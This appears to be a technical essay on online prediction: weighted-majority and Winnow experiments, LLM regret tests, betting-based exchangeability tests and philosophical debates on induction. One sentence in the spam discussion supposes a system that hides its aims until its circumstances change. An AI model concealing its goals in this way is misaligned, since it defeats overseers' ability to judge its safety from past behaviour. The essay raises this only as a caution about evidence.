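*Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997) compared a strict weighted vote with a randomised one on real data from two people's calendars, one with 1,685 events and the other with 554. The task was to predict each appointment's location, length, starting time and weekday. An existing system, CAP, did this with decision trees that it rebuilt every night from the latest 180 events.

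Blum's version of weighted majority has one expert for every pair of features, such as the type of event and the position of the people attending. Each expert looks up the last five events with the same values for those two features and predicts the most common result. Blum also tested Winnow, in which each expert covers one combination of values, such as meetings with graduate students, and gives no prediction for other events. Winnow raises the weights of correct experts only when the overall prediction is wrong. Raising them after every correct prediction made the results worse.

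| Method | Correct, first calendar | Correct, second calendar |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 53% | 43% |
| Weighted majority | 57% | 58% |
| Winnow, updated once a day | 59% | 56% |
| Winnow, updated after every event | 63% | 62% |

Learning immediately instead of overnight accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points by which Winnow beat CAP on the first calendar, and 6 of the 19 on the second. The habits behind the appointments changed over time, and Winnow's accuracy in predicting locations dropped around the start of each semester.

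When Blum replaced the strict vote with a random choice in proportion to the weights, accuracy did not change significantly on either calendar. This does not support Yudkowsky's prediction that the strict vote would do better, but it does not rule out a small advantage. The share of heads has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points in 1,685 coin tosses and 2.1 points in 554, so a difference of about a point could have gone undetected. A difference of 30 points, as in the earlier example where 30% of the weight is always wrong, would have been obvious.

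Voting and randomising may have done about equally well because Blum halved an expert's weight after every mistake. An expert with ten more mistakes than another has only about a thousandth of its weight, so a few good experts soon hold most of the weight. If they usually agree, choosing one at random usually gives the same answer as a vote. A gentler penalty would leave more weight with poor experts, which could make the difference between the two rules larger.

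### Language models as decision makers

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park, Liu and colleagues tested whether language models have low regret when they choose between options themselves. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B. In the basic test, they gave the model the losses of two options in all earlier rounds and asked for the probability of choosing each one next. They told the model to use this history, but did not explain how or ask for low regret.

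The models' regret per round usually fell over time on random losses and on losses that followed a steady or periodic trend. GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than Hedge. The models tended to randomise, as Hedge does, and their explanations of their choices often referred to each option's total or average loss.

For streams of 500 rounds, Park and colleagues shortened the prompt by giving GPT-4o only the total loss of each option. They then estimated the exponent with which regret grew in $T$, the number of rounds. An exponent of 1 means that regret grows in proportion to $T$. Follow the perturbed leader, the third method in the table, adds random noise to the totals and picks the option with the lowest result.

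| Losses | GPT-4o | Hedge | Follow the perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, bell-shaped | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Steady trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Periodic | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

On uniform random losses, doubling the number of rounds multiplies regret by about 1.8 for GPT-4o and 1.5 for Hedge. Neither these estimates nor a steady fall in regret per round proves that a model would keep improving. If regret per round were $0.1+1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, it would fall every round but stay above 0.1.

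GPT-4's results on adversarial losses depended on whether it could detect a pattern. It did well on the alternating losses that make follow-the-leader perform badly, because it detected the alternation and predicted the next round. In a second stream, the losses alternated for a time and then one option became permanently worse. GPT-4 had negative regret when it was given the full history, but much higher regret than Hedge when it was given only the totals, which don't show the order of the losses.

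Park and colleagues then added noise to the alternating losses. One option had a loss between 9 and 10 while the other's loss shrank towards zero, and the two swapped roles every round. Switching options each time would have worked almost perfectly, but GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo did so badly over 20 repetitions that the researchers could not rule out regret proportional to $T$.

The same happened with an adaptive adversary, who saw the model's probabilities and gave the maximum loss to the likelier option and none to the other. If the model gives one of the two options a 70% probability in every round, it loses an average of 0.7 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, while the better option averages at most 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the model's regret is therefore at least 2,000, compared with at most 59 for Hedge.

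Park and colleagues also had language models play repeated games against each other, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Regret per round usually fell in these games too but, as in the prisoner's dilemma, falling regret does not show that the players did well.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The adaptive test remains useful because any model that keeps favouring one option, whatever its ability, will have high regret against an adversary who can see its probabilities. A model that can run code could avoid this by running Hedge. Park and colleagues also found that transformers trained for low regret could handle the two streams on which GPT-4 failed.

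### Recorded data and live opponents

Several of these comparisons use recorded data, which do not change in response to a new predictor. The four-move model's score of 47.7 in rock-paper-scissors is valid only if the students would have made the same moves against it as they made against the program they played. They might have noticed patterns in its play and changed their moves. The calculation measures ordinary regret, but the benefit of switching to that model depends on policy regret.

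Even calendar data can depend on the predictor. CAP showed its predictions as default values, which the user could accept or change. If some users accepted a suggested time because it was convenient, the record overstates how accurate CAP would have been otherwise. Winnow still did better on the same record, so this effect would strengthen Blum's conclusion. Financial crisis warnings could instead look less accurate than they were, because if a government acts on a warning and prevents the crisis, the record shows a false alarm.

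Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by having each volunteer play against both programs in random order, so the results included any change in the volunteers' behaviour. Companies can similarly assign users at random to different predictors, although this works less well when users can talk to each other or when one spammer attacks both versions.

A live test covers only the opponents who take part. Tian's volunteers did not know how the program worked and had only 150 rounds to find out. Someone who had read the code could have kept track of its estimates and usually chosen the side it did not predict.

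## What would justify assuming that a stream is not adversarial?

The best grounds for assuming that a stream is not adversarial usually come from knowing what produces the data. Past data can refute the assumption but cannot establish it, so 5,000 rounds that looked random don't show that the next 5,000 will be random too. General arguments from past success support cautious methods such as Hedge better than they support the assumption. How strong the grounds need to be depends on how much harm a wrong assumption would do.

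### Testing for randomness by betting

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of the same items is equally probable. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, so evidence against exchangeability is also evidence against the i.i.d. assumption. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tests exchangeability with an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and makes bets that are fair if the data are exchangeable. If the gambler becomes rich, the data are probably not exchangeable.

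The gambler cannot bet on the data directly. A bet on "yes" at even odds is fair for a fair coin but not for a biased one, and exchangeability allows both. *Testing randomness* (2019) notes that if such bets have to be fair under every exchangeable distribution, the gambler's capital can never change. The gambler therefore bets on how each new item ranks among the items so far. After giving every item a score, such as its size or its forecast error, the gambler calculates

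$$p_n=\frac{(\text{items with a lower score})+\theta_n\,(\text{items with the same score})}{n},$$

where the new item counts as one of the $n$ items and $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, the new item is equally likely to have any rank. The values $p_1,p_2,\dots$ are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

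Each round multiplies the gambler's capital by $1+\varepsilon(p_n-0.5)$. The gambler sets $\varepsilon$ to 1 to bet on high values of $p_n$, −1 to bet on low values, or 0 to make no bet. If $p_n$ is evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

The test rejects exchangeability when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that this ever happens is at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. Rejecting at a capital of 100 therefore gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs.

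In a small example using a town's daily electricity demand, three gamblers share the starting capital equally. One bets on high values, one on low values, and one never bets. To keep the arithmetic simple, $\theta_n$ is always 0.5.

| Day | Demand | Rank, lowest first | $p_n$ | High bettor, per unit staked | Low bettor, per unit staked | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
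| 2 | 47 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 53 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 56 | 4 of 4 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 58 | 5 of 6 | 0.75 | 2.41 | 0.23 | 1.21 |

Demand seems to be rising, but a capital of 1.21 is very weak evidence. If every later day set a new record, the capital would pass 100 on day 19.

This simple version reacts slowly to late changes. On random data, a gambler who bets every time typically loses about 4% per round. After 5,000 random rounds, the high bettor would have about $10^{-98}$ of the original stake and would need more than 500 rounds to recover, even if every new item were the highest yet. The Simple Jumper, which Vovk and colleagues use, reduces this problem by pooling 1% of all the capital before each round and sharing it equally among the gamblers.

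Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine-quality data. They trained prediction models on white wines, then continued with 1,000 more white wines before switching to red. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay after the switch ranged from 29 to 720 observations, depending on the model and the score. In the slowest case, at least a quarter of the runs gave no alarm within 1,000 red wines.

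### What a test cannot rule out

A gambler earns money only from the kinds of pattern the bets are designed for. Suppose "yes" and "no" alternate, as in the streams on which follow the leader fails, and "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0. Then $p_n$ is high in one round and low in the next, so the high and low bettors win and lose in turn, and both go broke. A gambler who alternated between high and low bets would usually reach 100 in just over 20 rounds. *Conformal testing* (2021) develops tests for yes-or-no streams in which each outcome depends on the one before, as it does here.

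The Simple Jumper can also miss a change that leaves the average of $p_n$ at 0.5. For example, if a machine's measurements become more erratic in both directions, very high and very low values both become more common. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds curved betting functions that detect such changes. But no list of bets covers every pattern, and an opponent who knows the list can avoid the patterns it covers.

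Even a complete record of past outcomes can't show that a stream will remain non-adversarial. Suppose a source tosses fair coins for 5,000 rounds and then starts choosing outcomes to defeat the predictor. Through round 5,000, its outcomes have the same distribution as those of a source that tosses fair coins forever. If a test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm on the source that never changes, it has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm on the first source by round 5,000. Waiting longer does not help, because the source could change after 9,000 rounds instead.

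Rejecting exchangeability does not show that there is an adversary either, because rising demand, changing seasons or a new brand of thermometer can make data non-exchangeable without anyone trying to cause errors.

### Can past success justify trusting the future?

Inferring a stream's future from its record is an example of the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, presents it as a dilemma. To infer that the next 5,000 rounds will be like the last, we need a principle that the future resembles the past. We cannot prove this principle by logic, because a source can change without contradiction. Nor can we prove it from experience without circularity, because arguing that it will keep working since it has worked so far assumes the principle itself.

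The same circular reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of someone who always predicts the opposite of past patterns. Their predictions have usually been wrong, so by the same rule they should start to be right.

Schurz's solution builds on Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can. Reichenbach had given up trying to show that induction will succeed, and he compared it to an operation that may not save a patient but is the only possible remedy. His argument fails for ordinary induction, because a clairvoyant could in principle predict a stream that has no stable pattern. Schurz therefore applies induction to the methods themselves. This "meta-induction" gives more weight to methods that have predicted well, so it would soon follow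 a clairvoyant who kept succeeding.

The argument has two steps. First, a regret bound shows that meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method on every stream. For $m$ methods and $n$ rounds, Schurz bounds the regret per round by $1.77\sqrt{(\ln m)/n}$. In the running example, this gives a total regret of about 295 mistakes, compared with 118 for Hedge when the number of rounds is known in advance. Second, scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, so meta-induction now favours it. Schurz does not recommend follow the leader, because it has no such guarantee.

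The first step does not require the future to resemble the past, so the bound holds even on the stream that turns after 5,000 rounds. Because the bound holds whether or not a stream turns, we cannot use it to predict whether this one will.

### The no-free-lunch reply

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that no method is better than any other on average over all possible streams. Whatever has happened so far, half of the possible continuations have "yes" next and half have "no", so every method is wrong half the time on average. This seems to contradict the regret bounds, but the earlier game of two rounds shows how both can be true. The predictor again tosses a coin in round 1 and repeats the first outcome in round 2, but now we compare it with "always yes" alone:

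| Outcomes | Predictor's expected loss | Loss of "always yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes, no | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| no, yes | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| no, no | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The averages are equal, but the predictor is never more than 0.5 behind "always yes" and can be 1.5 ahead. Wolpert accepts that such "head-to-head" advantages exist and cites meta-induction as an example. He denies that they solve Hume's problem, because standard Bayesian decision theory uses only each method's expected loss, not how two methods' losses compare on each stream.

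Schurz (2023) answers in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that averaging over all streams itself makes an assumption. Giving every stream equal weight amounts to believing that the outcomes are fair coin tosses, in which case a forecaster can learn nothing from the past. Wolpert also averages over all possible probability distributions instead of all streams, but Schurz points out that this leads back to equal weights. Schurz illustrates this with an average over coins of every bias, which is a poor example because a forecaster who starts with that average does learn from past tosses. The point still holds for Wolpert's average, which covers all distributions on whole streams.

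Wolpert describes the theorem as a tool for comparing methods, not as a claim that all streams are equally likely. On this reading, it implies that we cannot expect one method to make fewer mistakes than another unless we consider some streams more likely than others. Anyone who assumes a random source with a gap between the experts therefore has to justify considering such streams more likely. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an adversary either. Of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible streams, only one makes a given deterministic predictor wrong in every round.

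### How far the argument from success goes

Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concludes that Schurz's argument comes closer to justifying induction than earlier attempts, but that it can justify following science only for now, because the record may favour another method later. The argument also requires science to have been so much more successful than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight. With Hedge's learning rate of 0.047, one of 16 experts must make about 155 fewer mistakes than each of the others to have 99% of the weight. Sterkenburg also argues that the guarantee would have to still hold when new methods join the list of rivals.

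Henderson doubts that the argument justifies ordinary induction even for the next prediction. Meta-induction's current agreement with science may not be enough to justify science, just as tossing coins is not justified when a toss happens to agree with careful scientific reasoning. This objection matters less to a forecaster who only needs a prediction, because following meta-induction directly gives the same answer.

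The remaining difficulty is similar to that of the source that turns. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, considers methods that have so far made the same predictions as science but will differ from it at some later time. They all have the same record, so we cannot choose between them by their records alone. Schurz would exclude such methods because they are needlessly complicated, but Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods already assumes something about the world.

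Schurz has since argued that meta-induction can sometimes justify a belief that data are exchangeable. This requires that the best combined forecasts hardly depend on the order of past events, that this holds in many different prediction tasks, and that the methods include some that would do well if the data were not exchangeable. Meeting these conditions is stronger evidence than one stream passing one test. But Schurz accepts that future evidence could overturn the belief, so the argument does not rule out a source that appears exchangeable now and becomes adversarial later.

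This argument is not enough to justify choosing a structured rule. Sterkenburg notes that accepting a weaker guarantee on all streams in return for a much better one on regular streams makes sense only if regular streams are more likely or more important. We have to look outside the stream to judge whether they are.

### Questions to ask about the source

The philosopher John Norton holds that an inductive inference is good when facts about its particular subject support it. Bakshi describes one of Norton's examples, in which Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals as barium chloride. The inference relied on a known principle about crystals, so it did not need a long record of successful predictions.

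Facts about a source can support an assumption about its stream in the same way. Four questions are especially useful:

- Does the source see the forecasts, or anything that reveals them?
- Does it gain when they are wrong?
- Can it act on what it has seen before the next outcome?
- Is the outcome one actor's choice or the sum of many?

| Stream | Sees forecasts? | Gains from errors? | Can act in time? | One choice or many? |
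|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rain | no | no | no | many physical causes |
| Town's electricity demand | a few large users may | rarely | a few large users can | many households and firms |
| Prices in a betting market | yes, through bets and prices | yes | yes, often within seconds | many traders, sometimes one large one |
| Spam | sees which messages get through | yes | yes | one sender per message |
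| Election | yes | seldom directly | yes, until voting ends | many voters |

Rain is the clearest case for assuming no adversary. For rainfall to start systematically going against a forecaster's predictions after 5,000 days, the atmosphere would have to respond to those predictions, which would contradict much of what we know from evidence other than rainfall records. Seasons and climate change still make i.i.d. data a poor assumption. The assumption of no adversary may also fail for the measurements, even if it holds for the rain. For example, if an insurance contract pays out when one rain gauge stays dry, someone may have a reason to cover the gauge.

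Having many users gives electricity demand forecasts some protection against adversarial behaviour. If 10,000 similar households make separate decisions, one of them can change total demand by only about 0.01%. This protection disappears if they all react to the same signal. A forecast of high prices this evening may lead thousands of people to run their washing machines in the afternoon, making the forecast wrong without anyone intending it. A steel plant that uses a third of the town's electricity should be treated separately, because its owner may gain from misleading the supplier.

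In a betting market, whether it is safe to assume that the stream is not adversarial depends largely on what the forecaster is predicting. Football players usually have no reason to make a forecast of the score fail, unless someone has paid them to fix the match. When the forecaster predicts the next price, however, other traders can profit from its errors and may notice a regular pattern in its bets. Treating prices as a fixed sequence therefore becomes less safe as the forecaster's bets grow.

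Spam meets all the conditions for an adaptive adversary. A long quiet period is weak evidence of safety, because the sender can change the stream as soon as they have a new idea or a reason to attack. Such a period is also weak evidence that a system is safe if the system might hide its aims until its circumstances change.

Voters see forecasts and can react to them, but few want the forecaster to be wrong, so it is usually better to model their reactions than to assume hostility. A forecast of the vote share is also much harder to sabotage than a forecast of the winner. In an election with a million voters, moving one candidate's share by a percentage point takes 10,000 votes, while a handful can decide a very close race.

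Answers to these questions also come from experience, so they do not solve Hume's problem, but they draw on much more evidence than the stream itself provides. We know how rain forms from physics and from measurements all over the world, so we know what would have to change for the stream to start behaving differently.

### When is the risk worth taking?

A small chance of an adversary can be enough to make a structured rule a bad choice. Ignoring constants, a rule such as follow the leader has a regret of about 28 in the running example if the stream is random with a gap of 0.1, and 5,000 if it is adversarial. Hedge's regret is at most 118 in both cases. If $q$ is the probability of an adversary, the structured rule has the lower expected regret when

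$$28(1-q)+5{,}000q<118,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q<\frac{118-28}{5{,}000-28}\approx1.8\%.$$

The break-even probability changes with the gap and the number of rounds:

| Gap | Rounds | Structured rule, random stream | Structured rule, adversary | Hedge | Break-even chance of an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 139 | 5,000 | 118 | none |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 55 | 5,000 | 118 | 1.3% |
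| 0.1 | 10,000 | 28 | 5,000 | 118 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 14 | 5,000 | 118 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 28 | 500 | 37 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 28 | 50,000 | 372 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 28 | 500,000 | 1,180 | 0.2% |

A larger gap helps the structured rule only slightly. Even if the rule had no regret on random data, the break-even probability over 10,000 rounds would be only 2.4%. With a gap below about 0.024, Hedge has the lower regret figure even if the stream cannot be adversarial.

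As a stream gets longer, the structured rule avoids more mistakes if the data are random, but the number of extra mistakes it could make if the data are adversarial grows faster. The source may also be more likely to become adversarial at some point during a longer stream.

Constants can matter as much as the gap. Using the proven bound of 85 for follow the leader on this random stream, instead of 28, lowers the break-even probability from 1.8% to 0.7%. But most departures from randomness do much less damage than an adversary. If the only realistic alternative is a drift that causes the structured rule to make 500 extra mistakes, that rule is the better choice as long as the chance of such a drift is below about 19%.

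The forecaster can also limit the damage by using the structured rule until a betting test raises an alarm, then switching to Hedge. With a delay of 720 rounds, regret is at most about 28 + 720 + 118 = 866, and the break-even probability rises to about 11%. These figures hold only if the alarm goes off, and an opponent who knows the test can choose a pattern that it misses. Monitoring the predictor's own regret is safer because it detects any stream that causes high regret.

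Best-of-both-worlds predictors build this kind of protection into the algorithm. If we ignore constants, such a predictor has a regret of 28 on the random stream and 118 on the adversarial one, so the structured rule no longer has an advantage. Suppose instead that protecting against both cases doubles these figures, to 56 and 236. The structured rule is then best only if the chance of an adversary is below about 0.6%, and plain Hedge is best only if it is above about 35%. A forecaster who can only place the chance between 1% and 30% should choose the best-of-both-worlds predictor.
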